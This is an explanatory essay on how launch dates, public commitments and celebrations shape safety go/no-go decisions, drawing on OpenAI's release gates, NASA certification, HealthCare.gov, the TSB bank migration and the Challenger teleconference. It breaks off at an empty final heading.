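# How launch dates, ceremonies and celebrations affect safety decisions at technology releases

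## What launches, launch dates and safety gates are

In spring 2024 the AI company OpenAI invited employees to a launch party for its new model, GPT-4o, before its safety team had begun testing the model for catastrophic risks, according to a Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal. A launch is when an organisation flies a technology, switches it on or opens it to users, often with a public event. Organisations commonly fix the date weeks or months ahead, before anyone can know whether the product will be safe to release. Since at least the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, accident investigators have asked whether such dates change safety decisions, and the same question now comes up at AI companies.

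### The stages of a release

In principle, a release runs in a fixed order. Engineers build a version. Testers try to find out what it does and how it fails. Reviewers, preferably people who did not build it, read the test results. Someone with authority then makes the go/no-go decision, the formal choice to proceed or hold. If the decision is "go", the launch, the announcement and the celebration follow.

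In practice the last two often start early, because journalists, guests and customers need notice. For example, SpaceX's Demo-2 mission was a 2020 test flight of a capsule carrying NASA astronauts. SpacePolicyOnline's *It's "Go" for Demo-2 Launch on May 27* reported that a review panel spent two days hearing from engineers and managers about every system on the rocket and capsule, then voted unanimously to proceed. A second review was still to come, but the public already had a launch time of 4:33 pm on May 27, with May 30 as a backup. Officials insisted that they would fly only when ready. So an early announcement is normal, and on its own it is weak evidence that anyone has stopped listening to the testers.

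Unlike a rocket, software can be released gradually. In a staged rollout, a company first gives the product to a small share of users and widens access only if no harm shows. AI companies also use new models internally before any public launch, so a model may be able to do damage well before its launch date. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about public releases.

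### How a safety gate works

A safety gate is a point at which a release may go ahead only if stated safety conditions are met. In the standard approach that Ziosi and colleagues describe, the organisation first sets its criteria for acceptable risk, then measures the risk against them. If the risk is too high, the organisation adds protections and measures again, and it releases the product only once the risk meets the criteria. Setting the criteria before the results arrive makes it harder to loosen them to meet a launch date.

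NASA's *Crew Transportation System Certification of Flight Readiness Plan* (2021) sets out a thorough gate for flights on which private companies carry NASA astronauts to the International Space Station. Its conditions are endorsement statements. Each NASA office signs its own statements once the supporting work is complete, and keeps a log that links every task to the responsible office and to the data that prove its completion. The company must supply evidence that the vehicle, the mission plan and the trained staff meet NASA's requirements, and NASA withholds the certificate if they do not. The people who want to fly therefore have to prove that the vehicle is ready, rather than doubters having to prove that it is dangerous.

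Each review ends with a poll in which every board member gives a recommendation. NASA also expects members to comment on problems outside their own specialty. The chair weighs the recommendations and decides. Anyone in the programme can raise a formal dissent, which may go as high as the NASA Administrator. If the chair accepts the risk and proceeds, the dissent stays on the record.

AI companies publish their gates in safety frameworks, which are rules on the tests and safeguards required before training or release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases its conditions on what a model can do. For example, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it could give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may release such a model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of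 severe harm, which the framework defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. It can then recommend release, ask for more testing or find the safeguards inadequate.

That group cannot block anything, though. The chief executive or a delegate makes the go/no-go decision and can do so without the group. Above them is a board committee, which OpenAI (2025) said in February 2025 can delay a release until the company has resolved safety concerns. These rules are from the framework's second version, dated April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach, and by August the company was preparing another version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical'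 Cyber Threshold* (2026). In September 2026 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the higher "Critical" threshold, in cybersecurity, and so needed stronger safeguards.

The NASA gate puts some distance between the company that builds the vehicle and the agency that certifies it, although NASA has its own interest in flying. At OpenAI one chief executive answers for both the product schedule and the gate. The wording also leaves room for judgement, since "sufficiently" has no number attached. Ziosi and colleagues found that AI developers apply their thresholds unevenly, some as tripwires for stopping and others as triggers for extra precautions, and that they often leave out a safety margin, the allowance for tests that understate what a model can do. OpenAI's framework itself treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities.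 A margin matters most when the evaluation window is short, because hurried testers have more chance of missing something. (The evaluation window is the time between testers getting the version that will ship and the release decision.)

Every gate also needs a way to handle a condition that nobody can meet in time. A waiver is written permission from a named authority to proceed without meeting a specific requirement. NASA's *Waiver FAQs*, which explain an older edition of the agency's project rules, tell managers to request waivers on a form and, past an early stage of a project, to submit each one separately. The flight-readiness plan has a similar device called an exception, in which the office concerned names the statement it cannot endorse, describes the risk and estimates when the work will be finished. Before the flight, either the work is finished or a senior manager accepts the risk.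 An exception normally covers only one mission.

An override is any decision to proceed when a gate's conditions were not met, or were met only because someone changed them. A waiver is a signed override. Unsigned overrides, such as when a manager shortens a test or decides that a worrying result falls outside its scope, are harder to study because their records look like those of an ordinary pass.

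### Four influences that arrive together

Schedule pressure is any influence of a target date on how much checking people do or how they interpret the results. The date usually comes with other pressures. A team may have a deadline, a public promise, a party to look forward to and a competitor about to release something similar, and it is easy to blame whichever is most visible.

A deadline limits the time available, even if the date is secret and no celebration is planned. If the deadline is causing reduced testing, testing should shrink as earlier work overruns, and moving the date back should restore it.

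Once an organization publicly commits to a launch date, postponing embarrasses a minister or annoys customers, so the people in charge demand stronger evidence of danger before they will stop, even if testers had all the time they wanted. To isolate this effect, researchers could compare projects with equally tight schedules, some with announced dates and some with purely internal ones. If public commitment matters, the projects with announced dates should postpone less often when testers report the same faults.

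A festive mood could affect a safety decision only by changing people's judgement. Experimenters can check for this by giving the same evidence to people in cheerful and neutral settings, with no deadline for either group. This is much harder to check outside the laboratory, because parties are scheduled around launch dates and the effects of mood and deadline are difficult to separate. An invitation sent before testing may also only show that the leaders already regard the decision as made, in which case cancelling the party would not change it.

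The pressure from a race depends on what the rival does, so it should ease if the rival slips by a month, even if the organisation's own launch date stays the same. A race can also change a safety gate's requirements, as well as the time available to meet them. OpenAI's framework has an explicit clause for this, which does not mention launch dates. OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and stay more protective than the rival.

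Telling the four apart in a real case requires dated records of when managers set the date, when they announced it, when testing began, what the testers found and what competitors did meanwhile. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. For example, an extra month of testing helps when the problem is a deadline, but may not when the problem is a promise.

### Why accidents cannot settle the question

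Much of the belief in launch pressure comes from disasters, and inquiries into disasters do often find a rushed schedule. That finding is weaker than it sounds. Take 1,000 launches, with invented numbers:

| | Failed | Did not fail | All launches | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rushed | 16 | 784 | 800 | 2% |
| Not rushed | 4 | 196 | 200 | 2% |

Studying only failed launches can't show whether rushing raises the risk of failure. Suppose 20 of 1,000 launches failed, and 16 of those 20 followed a rushed schedule. If 800 of all the launches were rushed and 200 were not, 2% of each group failed, and rushing made no difference. If 500 were rushed and 500 were not, the failure rates were 3.2% and 0.8%, so rushed launches were four times as likely to fail. In both cases, an investigator who studied only the failures would find that 80% of them were rushed.

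The arithmetic behind this is short:

relative risk = (rushed failures ÷ unrushed failures) ÷ (rushed launches ÷ unrushed launches)

Inquiries provide evidence about launches that went wrong. Launches that went well also need to be counted, but few people investigate a hurried launch when nothing goes wrong afterward.

Hindsight can cause a separate error. An investigator who knows the outcome may see haste and clear warnings where people at the time saw an ordinary week. Suppose the investigator wrongly classes two of the four unrushed failures in the table above as rushed. The apparent failure rate is then 18 in 802 with rushing and 2 in 198 without it, so rushing seems to more than double the risk even though it has no effect.

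Experiments suggest that errors of this sort are common. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, asked people whether a city should take precautions against a river flood. Some judged in advance, as if at an administrative hearing, and others judged parallel evidence after a flood, as if at a trial. Most of the first group thought a flood too unlikely to justify the precautions, but most of the second group found the city negligent for not taking them. *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (Temple Law School, 2023) reports that 24% favoured the precautions in foresight and 56.9% in hindsight, even though the hindsight figure includes people given jury instructions meant to counter the bias. *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* (Palo Alto University) summarises research in which professional judges who knew about a harm believed they would have foreseen it, and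 found negligence more often as a result.

The wider evidence on hindsight bias is somewhat mixed. *Complexity in simulation-based education* cites a count of more than 800 articles on the bias and notes that safety experts often see it as an obstacle to learning from accidents. But FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two failed replications and one successful replication of psychologist Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 experiment, on which much of that literature builds. Instructions can also reduce the effect. In *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew an outcome first put its likelihood at about 59%, then at 49% when told to judge as if in foresight. The bias is probably real, but its size depends on the setting, and it is large in the courtroom tasks, which most resemble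 an accident inquiry.

The design writer Edward Tufte judged the engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters for the space shuttle Challenger, incompetent because he assumed they knew the temperature at every earlier launch. *Tufte and the Morton Thiokol Engineers on the Challenger* (2002) replies that they had tried to get those temperatures but did not have them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan told Columbia Magazine that the official commission had misunderstood the language of NASA's managers, and therefore how they made decisions. According to PSNet's summary, *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), Vaughan's own account looks beyond schedule pressure to causes such as normalization of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a known fault because nothing has yet gone wrong.

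Inquiries are still the best source on how pressure can work, since they trace who knew what and who told whom. To learn how often pressure does harm, someone has to identify rushed launches before their outcomes are known, and include the ones that went well in the count.

### What dates and celebrations are good for

Large projects need a launch date so that people who never meet, including those who check safety, can have their parts ready at the same time. Before the GPT-4o launch, OpenAI's staff used the date to book human evaluators in several cities, ready to start as soon as the model arrived.

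A firm date also forces engineers, who can always improve a product a little more, to stop and freeze a version. Testers need a frozen version because each change ought to be tested, and results from last week's version may not hold for this week's. Whether the deadline helps or hurts safety depends a good deal on whether it marks the end of building or the end of testing.

Celebrations mark the end of long and often tedious work, thank people whose contribution users will never notice, and give a tired team a reason to stay for the next project. They can still do all of this if they are held after the test results come in.

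Finally, delay can harm people too. If a product treats a disease or fixes a security flaw, each month of waiting leaves people ill or exposed when they might not have been. These people are even harder to count than the rushed launches that went well, because nobody opens an inquiry when a useful product arrives late.

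## How a fixed date shortens testing: HealthCare.gov and the TSB bank migration

In right-to-left planning, managers choose the end date first and then fit the work into the time before it. The name comes from project charts, on which time runs from left to right. Left-to-right planners work out the end date by estimating how long each task will take. Both methods can produce the same plan at first, but when the work runs late, left-to-right planners move the date, while right-to-left planners have to take the lost days out of the remaining work.

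Late in a project, most of the remaining work is testing, because nobody can test a feature before it is built, or the whole product before all the features are in. So when managers announce a date and building then overruns, the testers start late but still have to finish by the original date.

Here is an invented example. A team has 100 working days before launch, and building takes 23 days longer than planned:

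| | Planned | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Days spent building | 70 | 93 |
| Days left for testing | 30 | 7 |
| Chance of finding the flaw | 78% | 30% |

The builders were late by a third, but the testers lost more than three-quarters of their time. The last row assumes that the product has one serious flaw, which takes testers 20 days to find on average, and that they find it at a constant rate. The chance that the flaw is still hidden after t days is then e^(−t/20), so:

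chance of finding the flaw within t days = 1 − e^(−t/20)

Extra testers help less than one might hope. If doubling the team doubles the rate, seven days of testing gives a chance of about 50%. Reaching 78% again in seven days would require working more than four times as fast as the original team.

The formula also assumes that testers could find the flaw on their first day. Some flaws appear only when all the parts are connected, or when thousands of people use the product at once. If the last part arrives two days before launch, testers have two days to look for those flaws, however long they have been testing everything else. Extra weeks of testing also won't reveal a flaw if nobody runs the one test that would expose it.

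Teams often try to make up lost time by testing finished parts while colleagues build the rest. But each later change can break a part that has already passed, so the team should rerun the earlier tests at the end. This step, called regression testing, falls in the last days before launch, when time is shortest.

### HealthCare.gov

HealthCare.gov is the US government website where people in most states buy private health insurance under the Affordable Care Act of 2010. It opened on October 1, 2013, and only six people managed to choose a plan that day. The HHS Office of Inspector General (2017), the US health department's watchdog, interviewed 86 people and searched about 2.5 million documents to find out why.

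The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, was still settling policy long after building had begun, and decided some questions about which benefits plans had to include as late as 2013. The main contractor, CGI Federal, had been warning in weekly reports since February 2012 that late decisions were delaying the work. In July 2013 a fairly simple component for creating accounts missed its date, and a week later staff counted 105 defects in it. In August managers started cutting features, including the Spanish-language site. By then both the agency and its contractors knew they would not finish testing before the launch. "You can't test what is not built," one contractor said. Nobody ever completed the end-to-end test, in which testers go through the whole site as a customer would, because the parts arrived too late.

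On September 26 officials ran a limited performance test and found that HealthCare.gov could handle far fewer simultaneous users than planned. They asked the hosting company to double the capacity in 72 hours, which it did. On launch day 250,000 people arrived at once, five times the number expected, and outages began within two hours. More hardware could not fix the software's problems. In some cases a single operation sent more than 100 requests to the database when it should have needed only one or two, and the agency discovered this only after the launch.

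The nearest thing to a safety gate was an "authorization to operate", in which a senior official accepts the security risk of running a system. The agency's chief information officer normally signs it, for one to three years, after security tests are complete. On September 24 the chief information security officer objected that the core system did not reasonably meet the agency's requirements, citing the lack of testing. Three senior officials, including the head of the agency, decided that someone above the chief information officer should sign. Three days later the head of the agency signed a six-month authorization despite the objection, on condition that staff completed the tests and monitored the site in the meantime. The authorization made a named official responsible for the risk and got the tests completed in December, but it did not delay the launch.

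The law required insurance coverage to begin by January 1, 2014, but let the health department choose when enrolment would open. Some staff and contractors nonetheless believed that the law fixed the opening date of October 1. The website for Medicare's drug benefit had set a precedent for delay by opening three weeks late. The inspector general found no formal discussion of delay among the agency's leaders, although they and their project managers had received 18 documented warnings between July 2011 and July 2013. Some officials feared that a missed launch would help opponents in Congress repeal the law. CGI Federal did not ask for more time because the White House had publicly committed to the date.

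It is less clear how much a delay would have helped. Repairing HealthCare.gov took two months, with help from engineers recruited from leading technology firms, and some faults appeared only under real traffic. A delay of two or three weeks would probably have improved the launch without making it good.

The inspector general considered the lack of clear project leadership, rather than the launch date, the most critical failure. It also blamed slow policy work, a badly managed contract and a reluctance to pass on bad news. The repair after the failed launch supports this view. The health department promised a site that worked for most users by the end of November, without consulting the agency managers running the repair. The team met that deadline, and the site's uptime rose from 42% in early November to more than 90% by the end of the month. The second deadline was also tight and public,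 but this time the team had clear leaders, a short list of priorities and tools that showed what was failing.

### TSB

TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, ran on computer systems provided by its former parent, Lloyds. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and planned to move it to a version of its own platform, which its subsidiary Sabis would build and run. The contract with Lloyds allowed TSB to keep using the Lloyds systems until 2024, but Sabadell expected the move to save about £160 million a year and wanted it finished by the end of 2017.

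The *Final Notice* (2022) from the Financial Conduct Authority, one of the two regulators that fined TSB, describes how that date shaped the work. TSB's planners told the board in 2015 that they had drawn up the plan "right-to-left" from the deadline and would need to check it against detailed requirements. When the board received the full plan in March 2016, the design work was three months behind, but the November 2017 target stayed. User acceptance testing, in which bank staff check that the system does what they need, was due to finish in March 2017. It was nowhere near finished by September, when managers told the board they could not meet the November target.

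The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022) records that TSB's managers admitted the old date had served as a "forcing mechanism" to keep people working at pace and had rested on "very little information". They said they wanted to set a new date only once, and with confidence. Nine days later, with the new plan still unfinished, TSB announced that it would move in the first quarter of 2018. Computer Weekly's *TSB IT meltdown has the makings of an epic* reported that the bank blamed the delay on a coming rise in interest rates, which might have confused customers. The reasons given to the board were a late data centre, flaws in the transferred data and unfinished testing.

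That September, consultants had estimated how long user acceptance testing would take, based on the previous five months. They estimated 33 weeks for all the tests, until May 2018, and 23 weeks for a reduced set of 38,848, until the end of February. The new plan, which the board approved on October 24, included 39,278 tests and allowed less than ten weeks for most of them. Managers assumed that Sabis would fix defects fast enough and that testers would find no new business defects. Testing finished in April, so even the consultants' estimate for the smaller set was optimistic.

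The new plan included 15 principles meant to protect testing, but managers departed from three of them to stay on course for April. They ran more work in parallel than intended and started dress rehearsals without first completing a clean trial transfer of the data. They also dropped the separate regression phase because they had run out of time, though they did some regression testing alongside other work. In February Sabadell told investors the move would take place on April 21.

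A board member had asked whether the programme was keeping to its principles, and on April 10 the board discussed a paper on the departures from them. According to the Financial Conduct Authority, the directors asked for an overall assessment of whether the bank had done enough testing but did not specifically challenge the missing regression phase. Managers replied that they would have the answer on April 18, the day the board was due to decide. At the same meeting, the board agreed to give Lloyds formal notice, which ended TSB's right to run a copy of the old system instead. On April 18 the directors had a 972-page memo, eight essential functions still had to pass testing or be worked around, and four of the twelve business areas had not yet signed that they were ready. The board agreed that day that the migration could go ahead, subject to those issues, and a sub-committee gave approval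 on April 19.

TSB judged a gradual move too difficult and costly, so it moved nearly all its customers in one weekend, with no practical way to return to the old system. The new system opened on the evening of Sunday, April 22. Within about an hour, TSB took online banking down because some customers could see other people's accounts. On Monday, only about one in ten internet banking login attempts succeeded. Which? (2018) reported that up to 1.9 million customers could not reach their accounts online or through the app. TSB did not return to normal until December. It received 225,492 complaints over the following year and paid £32.7 million in redress. According to the Bank of England, the two regulators fined TSB a total of £48.65 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority separately fined the former chief information officer, who had been responsible for the outsourcing to Sabis.

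### The celebration photographs

The story that staff celebrated as the bank went down is roughly true. Digital Trends, crediting the Guardian, described LinkedIn photos of IT workers celebrating at the offices that had handled the move, with captions such as "TSB transfer done and dusted!" The photos appeared that weekend, shortly before news of the problems emerged. Silicon UK's *Half Of TSB Customers Still Unable To Access Accounts* mentions glasses of champagne and adds that the post later disappeared. Sabadell also celebrated, in a press release quoted by MoneyWeek that hailed a "new milestone" in its history. Silicon UK dates Sabadell's announcement of success to April 23, the Monday when most internet banking logins failed.

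The engineers did have something to celebrate, since the customer data had transferred correctly. But the board had made its main decisions days earlier, so the photos are poor evidence that a festive mood affected those decisions. They are better evidence that people considered the job done once the data had transferred, even though the platform had yet to carry its full load of customers.

### Whether the date caused the TSB failure

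TSB could have delayed its April 2018 migration, but not by much. In January it had learned that it had to be on the new platform by June to keep using its existing method of calculating how much capital it must hold, and each new migration weekend required agreement from Lloyds and other firms. TSB had already postponed once, by more than five months, and the regulators accept that it always intended to migrate only when ready. That postponement gave testers several more months, as one would expect if the original deadline had been limiting their time. The extra months still did not protect regression testing, because defects kept arriving and managers had again announced a date before they knew how much work was left.

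As far as the regulators' accounts show, however, TSB did not drop the most important test for lack of time. The new platform ran on two data centres, both active at once so that one could take over if the other failed. TSB had planned to test them together under load, but in the weeks before the migration it accepted a proposal from Sabis to test only one. The Financial Conduct Authority concluded that testing both would probably have exposed a configuration fault that later blocked customers from online banking. TSB's IT staff had considered only the risk that the test would disrupt services already running on the platform. That risk existed because the bank had no separate environment for performance testing, according to a review that TSB commissioned from the law firm Slaughter and May, quoted by Tech Monitor. The Prudential Regulation Authority found that IT staff took the decision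 informally, left no record of it and did not report it upwards.

An extra month might have given someone time to question that choice, but nobody had identified it as a risk. The regulators put much of the blame on other failings, including TSB's failure to check whether Sabis could build and run such a system, its weak oversight of 85 further suppliers, and emergency plans that assumed problems would last days rather than weeks. IBM, which TSB called in after the failure, saw no evidence of rigorous criteria for going live, according to Finextra's *TSB testing inadequate ahead of IT migration*. TSB replied that these were early hypotheses formed after three days' work.

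According to Computer Weekly, Slaughter and May concluded that neither the platform nor Sabis was ready. TSB (2019) disputed parts of the review. It cited nine successful rehearsals and partial moves, a pilot with more than 1,600 employees, and written assurances from its suppliers, and it blamed much of the disruption on data centres that were supposed to be identical but were not. This fairly describes what the directors had been told, but it is a weaker defence of the testing, which was meant to check whether such things were true. The regulators also noted that several of the assurances described work the suppliers still expected to finish.

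### Time pressure in ordinary software work

A 2014 experiment on everyday software work found less harm from time pressure than these two failures suggest. Mika Mäntylä and colleagues had 54 people review software requirements and write test cases, with and without time pressure. Under pressure, the participants worked more efficiently, with no significant loss of effectiveness or motivation. The researchers concluded that moderate pressure for limited periods can suit straightforward, well-structured tasks. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a small loss of quality.

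A 2020 systematic review by Miikka Kuutila and colleagues found that people under time pressure tend to work faster but produce lower-quality work. The effect of pressure on whole projects is less clear. In a 2009 study of projects at a large technology firm, Ning Nan and Donald Harter expected moderate schedule pressure to speed up work and heavy pressure to slow it down. They found that pattern for tight budgets but not for tight schedules. However, they measured time and effort, so a project that finished quickly by testing less could have looked like a success.

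Experiments of this kind also give people a complete task and less time to do it. But HealthCare.gov's testers were waiting for software that did not yet exist, so working faster would not have helped them.

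## How doubts were handled before a launch: Challenger and Columbia

HealthCare.gov and TSB opened before testers had finished their work, but NASA was warned about the space shuttle Challenger in time to delay the launch. On the evening before, January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol identified the part that would fail the next day and advised NASA to wait for warmer weather. Managers discussed the advice for more than two hours, then decided to launch. The fullest record of that evening comes from the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission), which published long extracts from the participants' testimony.

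The doubts about Challenger concerned the rubber seals in its two booster rockets. Thiokol built the boosters in segments, and two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, sealed each joint. When a booster ignited, the pressure opened the joint slightly, and the first O-ring had to move into the gap within a fraction of a second. On earlier flights, hot gas had sometimes eroded a ring or leaked past it. Cold slowed the ring by hardening the rubber and thickening the grease around it. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, compared a cold ring to a brick pushed into a crack and a warm one to a sponge.

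### The evening before the launch

Challenger's launch had already slipped from January 26 to January 27, and just after noon on the 27th managers called it off again because of crosswinds. They rescheduled it for 9:38 the next morning and asked everyone involved whether anything would prevent a launch, and nobody mentioned the boosters. The forecast was for about 11 hours in the low twenties Fahrenheit, and at a 2 pm meeting managers discussed what the cold would do to the launch pad's drains, eyewash stations and fire-fighting water.

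Half an hour later Thiokol's engineers in Utah met to discuss the forecast. At 5:45 pm Florida time they telephoned the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, the NASA centre in charge of the boosters, to raise their concern. Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager there, thought Thiokol was recommending a delay and suggested warning Arnold Aldrich, who ran the whole shuttle programme. Lovingood's boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions that needed looking into, and decided not to tell Aldrich.

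The main teleconference began at 8:45 pm and linked Utah, Alabama and the launch site in Florida. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings below 53°F, their lowest temperature on any earlier flight. After that flight a year earlier, Boisjoly had found jet-black grease between the rings, a sign that hot gas had got past the first one. Someone objected that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, and Boisjoly replied that the cold flight had leaked much more. When asked to put a number on the danger, he said he couldn't. He and a colleague had been trying since October to get better data on how the rubber behaved.

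Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, asked his counterpart at Thiokol, Joe Kilminster, for a recommendation. Kilminster said he could not recommend a launch. Mulloy answered that nothing in the data changed the existing case for flying. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by Thiokol's reasoning, but added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. At some point Mulloy also complained that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, and that the shuttle might not fly until April under that rule. Mulloy doubted that anyone outside the room in Florida had heard this complaint.

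Kilminster asked for five minutes off the line, and Thiokol took about thirty. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, tried again to change the managers' minds, Thompson with a sketch of the joint and Boisjoly with photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw they weren't persuading the managers. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The four managers made the decision among themselves, and Mason and Lund remembered the discussion as calm and factual.

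At about 11 pm Kilminster came back on the line, said the data were inconclusive, and recommended launching. Thiokol's managers had agreed that the first ring could survive three times the worst erosion yet seen, and that the second ring would hold if the first did not. But since 1982 NASA had classified the joint in its list of critical parts as having no reliable backup. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke.

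Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, kept arguing with Mulloy and Reinartz. He told them he would not want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry. Around midnight, Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about rough seas facing the booster recovery ships but did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy later testified that his own level of management was responsible for the seal issue and had resolved it without breaking any launch rule. Aldrich, his superior Jesse Moore, the launch director Gene Thomas and the head of the launch site all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said after the accident that he was sure he would have stopped the launch had he known, which may be true but was easy to be sure of in hindsight.

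No safety specialist took part in the teleconference either, because nobody had thought to invite one, and none was on the team that managed the countdown. After many hours of testimony, the Rogers Commission noticed that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. At headquarters, one person spent a quarter of their time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. Marshall's safety office reported to the director of science and engineering, whose deputy was Hardy, so its staff would have had to contradict their own management.

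Early on January 28, an inspection crew measured about 8°F on the lower part of the right-hand booster. They did not report it, because no launch rule covered surface temperature. Challenger lifted off at 11:38 am. A lower joint on that booster failed, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people aboard.

### From proving it safe to proving it unsafe

Lund told the Rogers Commission that Marshall had always made Thiokol defend its readiness to fly. That evening, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready", and Thiokol could not do it. He recognised this only several days later. Boisjoly described the reversal in almost the same terms.

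The burden of proof can decide whether a shuttle launches, even when the evidence is the same. In an invented example, reviewers accept at most a 1% chance of losing the shuttle, but the data are so thin that the true chance could be anything from 0.5% to 30%. Engineers can't prove that the shuttle is safe, because the chance could be 30%, or that it is unsafe, because the chance could be 0.5%. The shuttle therefore stays on the ground if they have to prove it is safe, and flies if they have to prove it is unsafe.

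Lund had set himself the even harder task of proving "absolutely" that the motor would not work. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that nobody could have done this. Five of the six such joints in Challenger's boosters held, so a prediction that all the seals would fail would have been wrong.

Nobody seems to have decided to reverse the burden of proof. Diane Vaughan's *Targets for Firefighting Safety* (1997) gives the most convincing explanation of how it happened. Reviewers at Marshall were supposed to attack engineering arguments and demand numbers, because this kept weak cases for launching from getting through. Vaughan argues that they applied the same standard to a case for stopping. Demanding hard data makes a launch safer when the person answering wants to fly, but less safe when that person wants to wait because there are no data.

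The commission was less charitable and found that Thiokol's managers changed their position at Marshall's urging "to accommodate a major customer". This is plausible but rests on inference. Mason testified that Hardy's and Mulloy's remarks made little difference to him. Boisjoly felt that the managers were under great pressure to launch, but when asked for its source, he could cite only the comments and tone on the call, and he said he could not speak for the managers.

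### What the temperature data showed

The commission later published two charts of O-ring damage against temperature. One included only the flights with damage, and the other included every flight. Damage had occurred at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, so the first chart shows no obvious trend. The second looks very different, because the undamaged flights were all fairly warm. Counting the 23 earlier flights for which records of the joints exist gives this:

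| Temperature at the joint | Flights | Flights with O-ring damage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 65°F | 4 | 4 |
| 65°F or above | 19 | 3 |

If temperature made no difference, the seven damaged flights would be scattered at random among the 23, and the chance that they would include all four of the coldest would be:

7/23 × 6/22 × 5/21 × 4/20 ≈ 0.4%

That somewhat overstates the case, since anyone can choose 65°F as the dividing line after seeing where the damage lies. But leaving out the undamaged flights hides nearly all the evidence. It is the same error as studying only the launches that failed. A University of Waterloo teaching note uses the Challenger teleconference to warn students about judging a trend from part of the data.

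The note draws on a 1989 paper by the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, who fitted a statistical model to data from the earlier flights. They estimated at least a 13% chance of catastrophic joint failure at 31°F, the temperature they used for the launch, and about 2% at 60°F. The 31°F estimate is shaky because they had to extrapolate to 22 degrees below the coldest flight on record. Still, it shows why Lund's task was hopeless, since a 13% risk is far too high for a crewed flight but means the shuttle would survive about seven times in eight.

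Even a 2% risk per flight would give a 38% chance of losing at least one shuttle in a year of 24 flights (1 − 0.98^24). Waiting for a warm afternoon would probably have saved Challenger's crew, but the joint would still have been dangerous.

Thiokol's engineers could not have drawn the full chart that evening because they lacked some of the temperatures and had only a few hours to prepare. NASA's safety staff had less excuse for missing a simpler pattern that did not require temperatures. According to the Rogers Commission, only one of the first nine shuttle flights had damage in these joints, but more than half of the flights from the tenth onward did. Nobody had assembled the data, though Marshall's head of quality said that it "just jumps off the page" once someone does.

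### The pressure to fly more often

NASA had sold the shuttle to Congress as routine, economical transport. In 1985 it flew nine missions and projected 24 a year by 1990. The Rogers Commission doubted that NASA could have flown the 15 planned for 1986. Some departments at the launch site were working almost 28% overtime, and many contract employees worked 72 hours a week or more. Three weeks before the Challenger accident, tired workers preparing another shuttle contributed to a dangerous loss of liquid oxygen less than five minutes before its planned liftoff. Spares were so short that technicians had taken 45 parts from other shuttles to get Challenger ready.

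The commission also blamed NASA's "can-do" attitude, which made managers reluctant to refuse any request. They kept adding passengers late, including Senator Jake Garn and Representative Bill Nelson. Nelson took the place of an engineer from the satellite maker Hughes on the flight before Challenger's. The engineer moved to Challenger's crew three months before its launch, and two experiments came off the flight as a result. One manager complained that he spent more than half his time on unimportant late additions, such as an experiment with chicken eggs.

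The flight rate mattered more than tired technicians or missing spares, which did not make the O-ring joint fail, because it left too little time to learn from one flight before the next. NASA held Challenger's main readiness review on January 15, while the previous shuttle was still in orbit. Four days later, inspectors found O-ring erosion in that shuttle's boosters, too late for the formal review. Engineers had also begun a programme to repair the joint, but it was to take 27 months, and NASA kept flying in the meantime.

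The target also explains why Thiokol's advice was unwelcome. Waiting a few hours would have mattered little to NASA, but a permanent rule against flying below 53°F would have threatened winter launches for as long as the shuttle used those joints, which was the point of Mulloy's complaint about April. So the pressure that evening came mainly from the plan to fly often and only partly from the date of this launch.

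The effect of publicity is harder to assess. It may have made managers keener to launch Challenger, but there is no direct evidence that it changed the decision. The crew included a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe, and Columbia Magazine describes a country following the coverage closely. Vaughan notes that schoolchildren were watching in their classrooms, and argues that NASA's leaders flew civilians partly to make the shuttle look safe. A second delay in two days would have been embarrassing. But managers had postponed the launch the day before because the wind at the site was too strong, even with McAuliffe aboard and the cameras waiting. In the testimony about the teleconference, participants discuss temperatures, launch rules and the schedule, but never the audience.

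Even less evidence supports the rumour that the White House wanted Challenger in orbit for President Reagan's State of the Union address that evening. Everyone with a key role in the launch swore to the commission that nobody outside NASA had pressured them. The people who would have arranged a live link between the crew and the speech said that nobody had planned one, and NASA did not schedule such calls in the first 48 hours of a flight.

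### Whether managers traded safety for the schedule

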